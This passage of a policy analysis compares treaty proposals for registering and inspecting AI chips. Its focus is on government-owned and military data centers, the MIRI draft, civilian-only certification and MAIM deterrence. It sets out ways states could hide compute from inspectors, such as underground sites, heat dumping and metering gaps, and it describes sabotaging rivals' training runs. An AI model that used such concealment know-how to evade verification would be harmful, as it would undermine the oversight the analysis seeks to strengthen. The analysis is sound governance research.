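A state-owned company's existing data center in a country outside the agreement poses a further problem. Article VI presumes that the CTB will refuse any transfer of AI chips to such a country, and Article I reserves chips of this kind for parties. In response to the general objection that holdouts would undermine the agreement, MIRI has argued that a coalition can succeed without every country if it controls advanced chips, the factories that make them, and access to cloud computing. Those controls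 could plausibly keep new chips out of a non-party's territory, but they wouldn't put the existing data center on anyone's register.

### Who would see the register

An earlier version of the draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, gives the information to a different kind of body. It appears on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. It would create an International Superintelligence Agency with a conference of all parties and a council of 15 states, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. The duty to register covered clusters has the same deadlines and almost the same wording in both versions, but the versions differ in who checks the entries and who learns what the chips are doing.

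| | Web version | November 2025 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Council | 15 states, most decisions by majority | The United States and China at first, by consensus |
| Monitoring of declared clusters | By the agency | By the parties, with the CTB coordinating |
| Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | The agency's silence for 30 days counts as approval, unless it asks for more time | American and Chinese inspectors must approve in writing |
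| Information about declared runs | Stays with the agency unless it finds a violation | Goes to the United States and China |
| Chip transfers | The agency must have the chance to observe | The CTB must approve, and inspectors may observe |
| Yearly limit on chip production | None | The council may set one |

The change makes the paper more realistic about the two leading powers, neither of which is likely to trust an international agency's word about the other. Scher and colleagues say they want to support each country's own verification and leave existing intelligence work alone. But the change also gives a government more to lose by declaring a military or intelligence site, because its main rival could take part in monitoring the site. Under the web version, the government would disclose it to an international staff.

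The draft also gives other countries fewer rights than the United States and China. If France's defense ministry wanted to train a model above 10^22 FLOP, American and Chinese inspectors would read the code and could stop the run. France would have no such rights over American or Chinese military runs. In the web version, France has a permanent seat on the council and one vote, like every other member.

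The two commentaries also differ on whether AI data centers should count as military facilities. Scher and colleagues write that other agreements might prefer to classify them that way, while *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* says that other treaties might prefer to forbid that classification. Neither develops the point. The classification would matter for the register because governments usually guard military sites more closely than commercial ones.

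### The case for a complete inventory

New AI chips will soon outnumber the ones that exist today, so a treaty could simply track new production and ignore the old stock. Scher and colleagues reject this option. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The agreement has to keep every data center that could train superintelligence under monitoring.
2. The danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips. New production reduces their share of the world's total but doesn't make them any less capable.
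3. Voluntary declarations wouldn't give enough assurance. Some owners would refuse, and the United States and China would each assume that the other was hiding chips.
4. Inspectors can't check what a chip is doing unless they know where it is. Remote methods are immature, and an owner could decline the software update that enabled them.
5. States must therefore locate the existing chips and bring them under monitoring.

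The second premise is right for a halt, though it would be doubtful in a race. In a race, one country's 10,000 hidden chips matter less when the other has a million working on the same problem. Under a halt, no declared chips are doing that work, so they don't offset the hidden ones.

But this premise sets a standard that MIRI doesn't expect to meet. In a follow-up post on covert projects, MIRI guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would slip through. At the low end, if one government held them all and ran them for a year at 50% utilization, they would perform:

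10,000 × 9.9 × 10^14 × 3.15 × 10^7 ≈ 3 × 10^26 FLOP

That is about 300 times the prohibited total. At the high end, the chips would reach 10^24 FLOP in 34 minutes.

MIRI replies that the number of unmonitored chips should fall as they wear out and continued searching finds more of them. It thinks the remainder would probably be too small to be a major concern, though it admits that this is hard to predict. The missing chips would also have many owners, and 10,000 chips scattered among hundreds of university labs are no threat. The danger depends on how many hidden chips one government can connect without anyone noticing. By MIRI's estimates, intelligence services can probably find sites of around 10,000 chips, but smaller sites that are still dangerous could go undetected.

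The third premise describes the two governments convincingly, but it also applies to a mandatory register. A law can force a company to report, but when the chips belong to an intelligence service, the state filling in the register is the one under suspicion, even if reporting is compulsory. Scher and colleagues concede that consolidation may not give enough assurance if a country deliberately undermines its own search, so they fall back on intelligence gathering and challenge inspections.

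They also rely on sales records, reasoning that "even classified government programs will likely have sourced their chips through traceable channels". These records provide less assurance about China than about the United States. Appendix D estimates that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, and the paper notes that the country has its own emerging chip supply chain. American officials would know that a Chinese state project could draw on either source.

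The fourth premise has outside support. According to *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), states could verify rules for AI in data centers within a few years if they made a serious effort. In one scheme it describes, inspectors install special-purpose hardware inside the data centers, which they can do only at sites they know about. The premise may weaken once chips have secure built-in monitoring mechanisms, which an estimate cited by Scher and colleagues puts two to five years away. States might then not need to gather chips in declared facilities, though they would still need a list of the chips that carried the mechanisms.

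### Objections and replies

The objection most relevant to government-owned compute is that states would sign the treaty and then cheat. MIRI answers that leaders who took the danger seriously would accept invasive checks, spend billions of dollars improving them, and threaten to destroy the infrastructure of a country that refused. It calls this "verification at gunpoint". Owners could also keep using registered chips for permitted work, such as running existing models, so they would have less reason to hide chips.

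This reply assumes that leaders agree about the danger. A leader who thought superintelligence would kill everyone would have no motive to build it in secret, but one who thought the country's own scientists could control it would have a strong motive, and might sign the agreement to slow everyone else down. The register has to work against the second kind of leader.

Other critics have objected to the thresholds. One commenter on MIRI's post about them said that a ban at 10^24 FLOP might look extreme to policymakers, since the EU AI Act's threshold is ten times higher and California's frontier model law starts at 10^26. The commenter suspected that political feasibility had determined the existing thresholds. MIRI agreed and said its post had focused on the safety analysis.

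Another commenter argued that the drafters should begin with what anyone can enforce. If 10^20 FLOP were enough to build superintelligence, a single H100 could do it in little more than a day, and no register of large clusters would help. In its post on the thresholds, MIRI describes the limit of 10^24 FLOP as a gamble that this amount isn't enough to build superintelligence with the algorithms and data that exist when the agreement begins.

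That gamble gets riskier as algorithms improve. A December 2025 MIRI analysis suggested that the computing needed to match an existing model's capabilities might be falling 60-fold each year, far faster than the threefold rate in the paper. After a year at that pace, matching a model that had taken 10^24 FLOP to train would take about 1.7 × 10^22 FLOP, which an unregistered cluster of 16 H100s could perform in 12 days. The draft addresses this by restricting AI research as well as chips. If governments continued that research in secret, even a complete and accurate register of large clusters would gradually cover less of the dangerous hardware.

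### When states would first declare their own chips

Scher and colleagues don't expect governments to adopt the whole agreement at once. Appendix C describes a six-stage path, which they present as a hypothetical scenario and not a recommendation.

In the first stage, the United States, China and possibly other countries track AI hardware and make "limited declarations" of what they find. The appendix doesn't specify whether the declarations would include the governments' own chips.

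In the second stage, the United States and China would give each other confidential annual disclosures about "high-consequence AI systems". These would cover each system's purpose, capabilities and hardware, and the locations and capacities of the data centers. Other countries could voluntarily report how many large data centers and models they have. The disclosures between the United States and China would probably include a military AI project if its government regarded it as high-consequence. They probably wouldn't include a supercomputer that simulated nuclear explosions, because they cover AI systems, unlike the later register, which covers chips.

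During the third stage, the two countries would negotiate binding limits and test ways of verifying them. The duty to register every covered cluster, including government-owned ones, would begin only in the fourth stage, when the agreement takes effect. The last two stages cover preparing for superintelligence and eventually building it safely.

This order lets governments practice on less sensitive information, but it also gives a government that plans to cheat several years of warning. That government could build a secret site during the first three stages without breaking any registration rule, and buy the chips before Article VI monitoring began. Appendix B lists nonbinding steps that governments could take now, including avoiding building covert data centers and working with other countries that have sizable AI capabilities to share the locations of large data centers.

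## Lighter inspection for military and intelligence sites, and the search for hidden ones

The MIRI draft treats disclosing a data center's location and admitting foreign inspectors as separate duties. Article V's register records where the chips are, including military ones. Article VII governs what inspectors may do at those sites and makes allowances for secrecy.

### How closely inspectors may look

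Under Article VII, parties accept continuous on-site verification of total chip use at every declared cluster. The agreement's agency, the CTB, chooses the methods, and Scher and colleagues list several. Inspectors can work in the building, cameras can watch the racks, and instruments can measure power, heat and network traffic. Operators can declare the jobs their chips have run, and the CTB can have some of those jobs rerun to check whether the results match. Eventually, features built into the chips could monitor their use and let the Executive Council switch the chips off remotely.

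The CTB can also restrict how the chips operate. With 2025 methods, training a model requires chips to exchange data much faster than running a finished one does. Connecting chips with slow cables can therefore make training impractical while still letting people use existing models.

Paragraph 5 lets the checks vary by cluster, depending on how likely the cluster is to do AI work and on its "sensitivity as relevant to national security". A more sensitive site might have more automated checks, less physical access for foreign inspectors and stricter security rules for those who enter.

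Scher and colleagues explain that militaries and intelligence agencies may not want any monitoring, and that some of their machines exceed the 16-chip limit but are unrelated to AI. Someone must still confirm that, so Executive Council members would work with the agencies, through the CTB, to get the necessary information.

For example, a weapons laboratory might use its chips to simulate explosions. Scientific simulations often need 64-bit arithmetic, whereas AI training mostly uses 16-bit or 8-bit. Article VII allows the CTB to restrict the precision of chips' calculations, so a tamper-proof lock could limit the laboratory's machine to 64-bit arithmetic. Inspectors could then be fairly confident that nobody was training a large model on it, without learning what the laboratory was simulating.

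Paragraph 5 changes the methods but not the standard of proof. If the CTB can't get sufficient assurance, the chips must be powered off, including military ones. But the United States and China, unlike France, could each use their veto over the CTB to keep their own military clusters running.

Scher and colleagues concede that different rules for different clusters might hurt the agreement if countries see them as unfair. The veto makes this problem worse. Companies could also complain that they face closer inspection than an army with the same chips.

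The two criteria in paragraph 5 can also conflict. If an army trains models on 5,000 H100s, the site is very sensitive and is certainly doing AI work, but the draft doesn't specify which criterion takes priority. The likelihood of AI work should, because otherwise some of the most dangerous sites would get the lightest inspection.

| Case | Claim to lighter checks | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| A national laboratory's supercomputer | Strong if it mostly runs simulations | Inspectors still have to rule out AI training |
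| A classified intelligence data center | Strong | It may also do AI work |
| Commercial cloud capacity that a defense ministry rents | Unclear | One secret customer might make a whole commercial cluster "sensitive" |
| A private lab training a model under military contract | Arguable, if the work is secret | The chips are certainly doing AI work |
| A state-owned company's data center abroad | Weak, unless it does secret work for the state | The host country may disagree about what is sensitive |

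If military sites got lighter inspection, governments would have a reason to label ordinary AI data centers as military, so the difference between the two versions' notes on that label matters here too. It would then be safer to forbid the label, as the web version's notes suggest other treaties might.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes keeping AI data centers away from sensitive military facilities, because inspections and chip tracking at those facilities could leak secrets. Inspectors could then inspect an army's AI chips without entering its bases, but the separation would not protect secrets stored on the computers.

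### Classified data and the models trained on it

Article VII's allowances don't relax Article IV's rule that American and Chinese inspectors must approve larger training runs on-site. Lighter inspection therefore mainly helps sites that run existing models or do no AI work. An intelligence service that wanted to train a larger model on intercepted messages would have to admit inspectors from both countries.

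Article IV would let CTB staff see the data only under supervision, with a log of who looked at what and protections against copying. They could review it at the site or through a CTB-approved secure system. If the state withheld too much, the CTB could refuse to allow the training run.

The trained model is harder to protect than the data. The CTB may request the finished model and its checkpoints, which are copies saved during training. Language models can memorize passages from their training data, so a copy might reveal some of the intercepted messages.

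Article X requires the CTB to give the United States and China all the information it receives, unfiltered. Article XIII, on testing models, denies parties access to models they didn't train unless the owner agrees. If the CTB held a copy of an American agency's model, China could cite Article X to demand it, and the United States could cite Article XIII to refuse. A sentence giving Article XIII priority would resolve this conflict.

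### What a declaration gives away

Lighter inspection doesn't help a government that objects to declaring the site in the first place. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the proceedings of a workshop, notes that states are reluctant to reveal the full scope of their military capabilities. For data centers, the objection can be set out in four premises:

1. A declaration reveals a secret site's location and capacity.
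2. A rival can use this information to plan an attack or to direct its spies.
3. The rival wouldn't have found the site otherwise.
4. The harm is greater than the benefit of learning about the rival's own sites.

Governments that accept all four would want to leave military and intelligence sites off the register.

The MIRI draft calls for detailed declarations, including serial numbers and the links between chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between declaring that one owns chips and declaring what one does with them. It considers ownership less sensitive, because a list of data centers doesn't contain the models and algorithms that a competitor would want to steal. This argument is convincing for companies and national laboratories, but less so for an intelligence service, which may want to keep a site's existence secret.

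Baker and colleagues respond to the concern about targeting by arguing that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, despite a similar risk. START I included a classified agreement to exchange coordinates and site diagrams, so the two sides could share this information without making it public. Baker and colleagues add that deterrence and physical shielding could reduce the danger.

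Cold War governments could keep part of their nuclear forces safe on submarines even if an enemy knew every base on land. A data center can't move, and a missile or a cyberattack on its cooling system could disable it. The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues would put chips in known places partly so that other countries can disable them if a government breaks the agreement. A state that declares a site is therefore knowingly giving its rivals a target, which it might accept if they did the same.

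The weakest premise is that the rival wouldn't have found the site otherwise. Intelligence agencies probably already know about very large data centers, so declaring one reveals little. Declaring a cluster of 1,000 chips in an ordinary government building gives up a real secret, but other countries also learn the most from such a declaration, because they might never have found the cluster themselves.

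Whether the harm outweighs the benefit depends on how dangerous governments think AI is. In *Governing dual-use technologies*, Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) expect states to allow more transparency when they perceive greater risks. They cite the United States, which rejected a proposed way of verifying the Biological Weapons Convention out of concern for proprietary information.

The objection is a good reason to keep declarations confidential and limit access to the sites, but it doesn't justify a general exemption, which would cover the places best suited to a secret project.

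### Managed access, and what it can't hide

The Chemical Weapons Convention lets inspectors into military sites while protecting secrets. A member that suspects another of cheating can request a challenge inspection, which the suspected state can't refuse. Inspectors can begin within 12 hours of notification, according to Wasil and colleagues.

The convention makes this tolerable through managed access, rules that let the host shield secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. Before inspectors enter a room, the host may remove papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may also ask inspectors to search only a sample of buildings, which they choose. If the host withholds access, it must make every reasonable effort to prove its compliance another way.

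These rules would work well for secrets near an AI data center, such as aircraft or documents, but they would not protect what is on the computers. A chemical inspector can still take samples in a room where the host has logged off every computer. In a data center, the computers hold both the secrets and the evidence of a violation, so logging them off would hide both.

An AI treaty therefore needs a way to test what chips have done without revealing the details. Baker and colleagues outline one that works roughly as follows:

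- The host declares the code, data and models involved in its large AI jobs.
- A separate computing cluster, whose security both sides have checked, repeats part of the work and tests whether it complied with the rules.
- The cluster releases very little information, perhaps only a pass or a fail.
- Meters at the data center show whether the declared jobs account for all the computing the chips did.

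Baker and colleagues aim to protect state secrets as well as corporate ones, although they don't design a separate system for military sites. Inspectors who write new tests as they go would be more flexible than fixed software, but they would also learn more secrets. One remedy that Baker and colleagues mention, citing *Verification for International AI Governance*, is to use volunteers as inspectors and physically isolate them. The parties could also use AI inspectors and wipe their memory afterward.

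*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) offers a simpler version of the same compromise, in which inspectors would get enough access to rule out unauthorized training but not enough to see exactly what tasks the computers perform. It doesn't discuss military or intelligence sites separately.

Baker and colleagues warn that a government could probably get around the technical methods until engineers make substantial progress. Scale is another problem, because the researchers focus on thousands of chips running for months, while the MIRI draft prohibits training that 1,000 H100s could finish in 12 days. At a site with 100,000 H100s, a metering error of 1% equals 1,000 chips.

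In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) concludes that, with preparation, verifying AI agreements does not have to be harder than the nuclear verification that states have already managed. That preparation includes developing secure, affordable methods of checking hardware without exposing private information. Until those methods exist, governments with secret data centers will have to choose between admitting inspectors and switching off the chips.

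### Finding what a state leaves out

Lighter inspection could help a government hide chips. An army could, for example, declare a cluster of 1,000 H100s and keep another 5,000 in the same building, behind a door that foreign inspectors may not open. The extra chips would draw about 3.5 megawatts, so a meter on the whole building's supply should reveal them unless other equipment there also uses a lot of power. Baker and colleagues also suggest copying the IAEA's practice of checking a facility's design for hidden rooms, including during construction.

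Entirely undeclared sites are harder to find. The power figures in the table below cover only the chips, and the training times assume 8-bit arithmetic at 50% utilization, as before.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Could others find it, according to Scher and colleagues? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 70 megawatts | 2.8 hours | Yes, easily |
| 10,000 | 7 megawatts | 28 hours | Probably |
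| 1,000 | 0.7 megawatts | 12 days | Unclear |

These estimates are for data centers in general, and a state could take extra steps to hide one. Wasil and colleagues list building underground, pumping the heat into a large body of water and placing the data center inside a power plant. An army could use several of these methods on land it already controls, but it would still need chips. Like the MIRI draft, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes monitoring chip factories, but that wouldn't find chips a government had bought before the monitoring began.

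#### Intelligence sharing

Article X depends on the parties' own spies and satellites. The CTB has a division to receive their findings but no intelligence service of its own. Parties promise not to interfere with one another's national technical means, such as satellites, or impede them through deliberate concealment. A government that camouflaged a data center to hide it from satellites would therefore break the agreement, regardless of what the chips inside were used for.

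Baker and colleagues think countries with weak intelligence services could rely on stronger ones. A third country could expect the United States and China to watch each other closely, since each has its own reasons to do so.

#### Whistleblowers

Scher and colleagues admit that states may be unable to gather intelligence on work inside a rival's military facilities. They hope insiders will report it, and the record of earlier treaties suggests this can happen. As Wasil and colleagues recount, defectors exposed the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons program, which had gone undetected under the Biological Weapons Convention. In 2002, an Iranian opposition group revealed Iran's secret nuclear work.

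Article X of the MIRI draft protects officials and contractors, as well as company employees, who report violations to any party to the agreement. Under the 2023 treaty, an engineer at a secret military site who made such a report would probably have had no protection. The MIRI draft also forbids criminal proceedings against whistleblowers, which would override secrecy laws for disclosures about violations. A government running a secret project would probably prosecute them anyway, so the promise of asylum for them and their families matters more, if they can leave the country.

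The draft offers no rewards for reporting, because they might look like payment for betraying one's country. Under US securities law, by contrast, whistleblowers can receive 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their information.

Large projects have more potential informants. Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, not including most of the people who built and maintained the data centers. But a government could use a smaller team and watch it closely, and it will need fewer people as AI does more of the research.

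#### Challenge inspections

If intelligence or a whistleblower points to a site, any party may request a challenge inspection. Once the Executive Council approves it, the host must grant access within 24 hours. In the meantime, officials can watch the site and search people and vehicles as they leave. The searches would stop anyone from driving away with the chips, but someone could still send out a finished model, which is a file, over a cable. A site with 10,000 H100s could also perform about 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP in those 24 hours, not far below the prohibited total.

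The more serious weakness is that the Executive Council must approve each inspection by consensus, and the draft doesn't stop a member from voting on its own case. China or the United States could therefore block an inspection of its own military sites. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the 41-member council vote against it.

A veto would at least look suspicious. Baker and colleagues note that other countries could treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, as they do in nuclear nonproliferation. Article XII also lets a party with credible evidence act without the council's permission, first with measures such as sanctions and, as a last resort, with sabotage or military force. But an inspection is a much safer way to settle a suspicion, and could show that it was wrong. Barring members from voting on their own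 sites would fix the problem, but the agreement might then lose the support of the two countries it most needs.

The draft also caps challenge inspections at 20 a year in each party's territory. Appendix D suggests that inspectors might visit every aluminum smelter, because smelters use enough electricity to disguise a data center. In a country with a large aluminum industry, those visits could use up the year's 20 inspections unless the government agreed to routine visits.

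### Relying on espionage and deterrence

Some strategists doubt that a ban would restrain governments at all. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by AI safety researcher Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Schmidt and Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, argues that armed forces want the same dangerous capabilities that a moratorium would forbid. It also argues that without verification, each side would fear the other's secret work and continue its own, and that states would break their promises unless threatened with force.

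Hendrycks and colleagues propose a standoff that they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with nuclear deterrence. If one state tried to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would spy on the project and then disable it. The rivals could start by secretly corrupting its training runs, move on to open cyberattacks and finally bomb its data centers. Knowing this, governments would hesitate to attempt such a project. In their view, this situation largely exists already and doesn't require lengthy treaty negotiations.

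In its basic form, MAIM doesn't require a government to declare anything. Public ownership gives no protection, since rivals would want to disable a state-run project to build superintelligence. MAIM still overlaps with the MIRI draft, which also relies on spies and permits sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, which would help rivals avoid attacking data centers that only run consumer services. They also think AI systems might eventually inspect classified code on-site and report only whether a project complied.

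Their approach avoids the council's veto, because a state can act on its own intelligence. But it removes the process for resolving a mistaken suspicion before someone attacks. It could also encourage secrecy, since rivals can't sabotage a project they can't find.

Hendrycks and colleagues think hiding or protecting such a project would be impractical. They estimate that an underground site for the world's largest supercomputer would take three to five times as long to build as a normal data center and cost several hundred billion dollars. They add that rivals could sabotage it during construction, but acknowledge that smaller underground facilities are much easier to cool. Deterrence therefore works best if superintelligence requires an enormous data center. If a few thousand chips were enough, a government could put them in an existing bunker, and rivals might not know the project existed.

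## Proposals that cover civilian developers only

Because military and intelligence sites are so hard to inspect, a treaty could leave them out and regulate everyone else first. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) makes the fullest case for this approach. The paper, written by people from universities, research institutes and Microsoft, designs an institution but does not draft a treaty, so the system's coverage depends on how the paper defines "civilian".

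### How certification would work

The proposed International AI Organization (IAIO) would judge governments by how well they regulate AI. It would work in four steps:

1. States with advanced AI industries set up domestic regulators, and the IAIO works with them on minimum safety standards.
2. Each state writes the standards into its own law and enforces them on its own companies.
3. The IAIO checks whether the state has adopted the rules and can enforce them. If so, it certifies the state's whole jurisdiction.
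4. Certified states refuse to import goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states. They can also refuse to sell those states AI chips.

The closest model is civil aviation, where the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) audits how well each state oversees its airlines. ICAO can't ground a plane, but the US Federal Aviation Administration can bar a country's airlines from operating in the United States if the country falls short of ICAO standards.

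Trager and colleagues also describe a stronger version, in which the IAIO would certify a state only if it had written the trade restrictions into its own law. Punishing a country that breaks an agreement normally takes political effort, which each government would rather leave to others. If the restrictions are already law, they apply by default, and a government would have to make an effort to stop them. This version would be harder to launch, though, and might unravel if a few large markets left.

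Within each country, companies would need a license to train a model with more than about 10^24 FLOP, the level at which the MIRI draft bans training altogether. AI firms and large data centers (the suggested threshold is 1,000 chips) would need licenses too. Operators would have to account for every chip they bought from manufacturers, turn away unlicensed developers and report customers who trained frontier models.

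These reports would go to the domestic regulator, which would act as a "firewall" between companies' technical secrets and foreign officials, so other states would not automatically see a list of even the private data centers. Trager and colleagues suggest that the IAIO could track who owns AI chips for civilian use and where they are, and they recommend exploring an ownership registry. They add that this information might help later efforts to regulate non-civilian AI. In a note near the end, they favor tracking all specialized AI hardware, which would include an army's, but they consider this slightly outside the paper's scope. The proposal does not oblige governments to declare their own military or intelligence chips.

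### Where civilian AI ends

The paper counts AI as civilian unless developers build it "under the direct authority of the state" and for a sensitive purpose, such as military or intelligence work. State ownership alone doesn't exempt a system from licensing, so a national laboratory that trained a climate model would need a license like any other developer.

The introduction, however, separates civilian from "state/military" AI by "the application context of the technology", which depends on what a system is for, not who builds it. Classifying systems by purpose usually gives the same result as classifying them by developer, except when a company builds a system for an army.

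| Case | Exempt, judged by who builds the AI and why? | Exempt, judged by application? |
|---|---|---|
| A national laboratory's supercomputer | Only for sensitive work, such as weapons design | Only for military work |
| A classified intelligence data center | Yes | Yes |
| Commercial cloud capacity that a defense ministry rents | The ministry's models are, but the provider still needs a license | The same |
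| A private lab training a model under military contract | Probably not, because the lab builds it | Yes |
| A state-owned company's data center abroad | Not if its work is commercial | Not if its work is commercial |

Suppose an air force pays a company to train a large model for planning operations. The company's engineers design the model and train it on the company's chips. Under the definition, the company needs a license because the state isn't building the system and arguably has no direct authority over it. If the exemption depended on the model's application instead, the model would count as military and the company wouldn't need a license. A government that wanted the exemption could probably meet the stricter definition too, by formally putting an officer in charge of the project.

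Such work is common enough for the ambiguity to matter. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes partnerships between defense contractors and leading AI companies to build military applications on frontier models. A company may train one general-purpose model and adapt it for many customers, including the army. Exempting the original training run because one customer is military would exempt most of what the system is meant to regulate.

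The EU AI Act has better wording for models sold to both military and civilian buyers. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), the act excludes systems placed on the market "exclusively" for military, defense or national security purposes. It would not cover a purely military model, but it would cover one that a company also sold to hospitals.

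*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) recommends declarations that disclose military funding and commit institutions to keeping civilian and military staff, models and infrastructure separate. These declarations would at least let a licensing authority tell when a civilian lab was working for a military.

Certification handles data centers abroad better than the compute-cap treaty or the MIRI draft does. If the host country isn't certified, certified countries won't buy products made with its AI, and those that control chip exports won't sell it chips, regardless of who owns the data center. These restrictions put little pressure on a company that works only for its own government, because that government can keep buying from it.

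### The case for starting with civilian AI

Trager and colleagues argue that states should put civilian AI regulation first because companies lead the field, arms control takes too long, and civilian rules are feasible now and could prepare the way for military ones. They also think competition between armed forces could be much fiercer than competition between companies, and they want states to regulate military AI in parallel.

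#### Companies lead the field

Trager and colleagues expected the serious risks to appear first in the private sector because American companies invested about $47 billion in AI in 2022, while the US government invested about $3 billion, according to figures they cite.

Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, observes that a small number of private firms largely determine what frontier AI gets built, how quickly and with what safeguards. That is the situation without a treaty, and strict rules for companies would give governments a new reason to develop frontier AI themselves. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* instead assumes that governments play a major role in AI development and that well-resourced states try to defeat verification. These assumptions are safer for a treaty that bans something governments want.

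#### Arms control is slow

The talks on autonomous weapons support this claim. Chesterman recounts that the subject reached the agenda of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons in 2014 and that an expert group has met every year since 2017. In November 2026 the convention's 128 parties again failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban (Ziegler, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, 2026). Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report, according to Løvold (*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, 2026). The experts will keep drafting until 2028, and governments have left them to recommend whether the result should be legally binding (日本時事新聞, *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く*, 2026).

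Some of the delay has causes that a treaty on chips could avoid. The convention works by consensus, so one country can block an agreement. Negotiators have also spent years debating what counts as an autonomous weapon and what "meaningful human control" requires, but counting chips requires neither definition. However, Chesterman notes that the countries most able to deploy such weapons have tended to be the least willing to accept even nonbinding commitments. The United States and China would be in that position on AI.

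How quickly states accept military limits also depends on how frightened they are. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, argues that a strong belief in the danger of nuclear war led states to accept inspections they might otherwise have rejected as expensive or intrusive. States would need to be similarly afraid before they signed a ban on superintelligence, and by then the slow pace of ordinary arms control would be a weaker reason to exclude militaries. It remains a good reason to exclude them from the licensing system that Trager and colleagues propose, which states could adopt while much less alarmed.

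#### Civilian regulation has working models

International regulation of civil aviation and money laundering offers good precedents. Civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, even though passenger numbers grew many thousandfold. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, reported that the share of countries complying with its recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022. Such systems can also start quickly. In late 1944, 52 governments took about a month to negotiate the Chicago Convention, which established the International Civil Aviation Organization.

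AI hasn't followed that pattern so far. Trager and colleagues wanted a global summit to agree on milestones for the new regime and finish that process within six months. More than three years after the proposal, the IAIO doesn't exist. Chesterman describes the global response to AI, including civilian rules, as overwhelmingly nonbinding. He recalls that when the UN discussed AI in 2024, there was "no appetite and even less money" for ambitious new institutions. Leaving out the military may make agreement easier, but it hasn't been enough to produce one.

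One likely reason, according to Trager and colleagues, is that the great powers' interests in AI diverge, whereas they share an interest in safe aviation and in preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. Each may also see international monitoring as a chance to study its rivals' best AI companies. The firewall is meant to reduce this problem.

The aviation precedent also exempts the military. The Chicago Convention applies only to civil aircraft and excludes those used in military, customs and police services. This exemption does little harm because a badly maintained military aircraft mainly endangers its crew and the people below, whereas a military AI system that escaped its operators' control could harm people anywhere. The precedent shows that states will sign an agreement with such an exemption, but not that the exemption would be safe for AI.

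Trade pressure works on companies because they want to sell abroad, but armies don't build models for export. Losing access to foreign chips would hurt an army badly, but the IAIO would check only how a state regulated civilian AI, so a country could run a reckless military program and remain certified.

#### Civilian rules as a testing ground

Trager and colleagues suggest three ways civilian rules might influence armies:

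- Armed forces buy technology from civilian suppliers, so safer civilian products should make military systems safer.
- Civilian standards may become the benchmark by which people judge military AI.
- Regulators can try out monitoring techniques on companies before anyone applies them to armies.

The first of these is plausible, since military systems increasingly rely on commercial cloud computing and models. But an army may object to a supplier's restrictions. In early 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked that the company's Claude model not be used for lethal decisions or mass domestic surveillance. A public dispute with the US Department of Defense followed, which Chesterman describes. Amodei's request concerned how the model was used, though, and an army might welcome a standard that only made a model more reliable.

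There is little public evidence that formal rules have spread. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* reports that exclusions for defense and national security recur across the countries it covers. Those areas fall under separate rules that governments often don't publish, so outsiders can't tell whether armies have copied civilian standards or have none.

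The best of the three arguments is that civilian rules would test monitoring techniques. If regulators learned to track every civilian chip from factory to data center, governments could use the same methods on their own chips. Even before they did, the civilian records would provide some information about military holdings. Suppose manufacturers had sold a country a million chips and 900,000 were recorded in its civilian data centers. The other 100,000 would be in small private clusters, smuggled out, scrapped or in government hands. Foreign governments could ask about those chips if they could see the totals, but the firewall might prevent that.

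Covering only civilian developers at first could also make military rules harder to agree on later. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) warns that unless countries agree early to avoid secrecy, they may be unable to trust each other not to run undetectable AI projects. It raises the possibility of banning data centers in bunkers or on submarines. Such a ban is easier to accept before anyone has built these facilities. A government that had spent ten years filling exempt sites with chips would have much more to lose by declaring them.

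### Moving the work into exempt facilities

The main objection to a civilian-only regime is that developers could continue restricted work in state facilities. If a regulator refused to license a dangerous model, the government could transfer the project to its armed forces, and the rules would no longer apply.

A government could do a large amount of computing this way. On the usual assumptions (8-bit arithmetic at 50% utilization), 10,000 H100s perform about 9.9 × 10^18 FLOP per second.

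| Total training | Time for 10,000 H100s | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 28 hours | Above this, companies would need a license |
| 10^25 FLOP | 11.7 days | The EU AI Act's threshold for models with systemic risk |
| 10^26 FLOP | 117 days | About 30 times MIRI's estimate for DeepSeek-V3 |

The site would have ten times as many chips as a data center that needed a license. At the 2025 price MIRI gives, the chips would cost roughly $310 million, about a tenth of what the US government invested in AI in 2022. Power, networking and the building would cost extra.

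Construction wouldn't delay a determined government for long. Finke reports that the fastest buildout of a frontier data center so far took around four months. If an army matched that and then trained a model for 117 days, it could finish a 10^26 FLOP training run about eight months after deciding to build.

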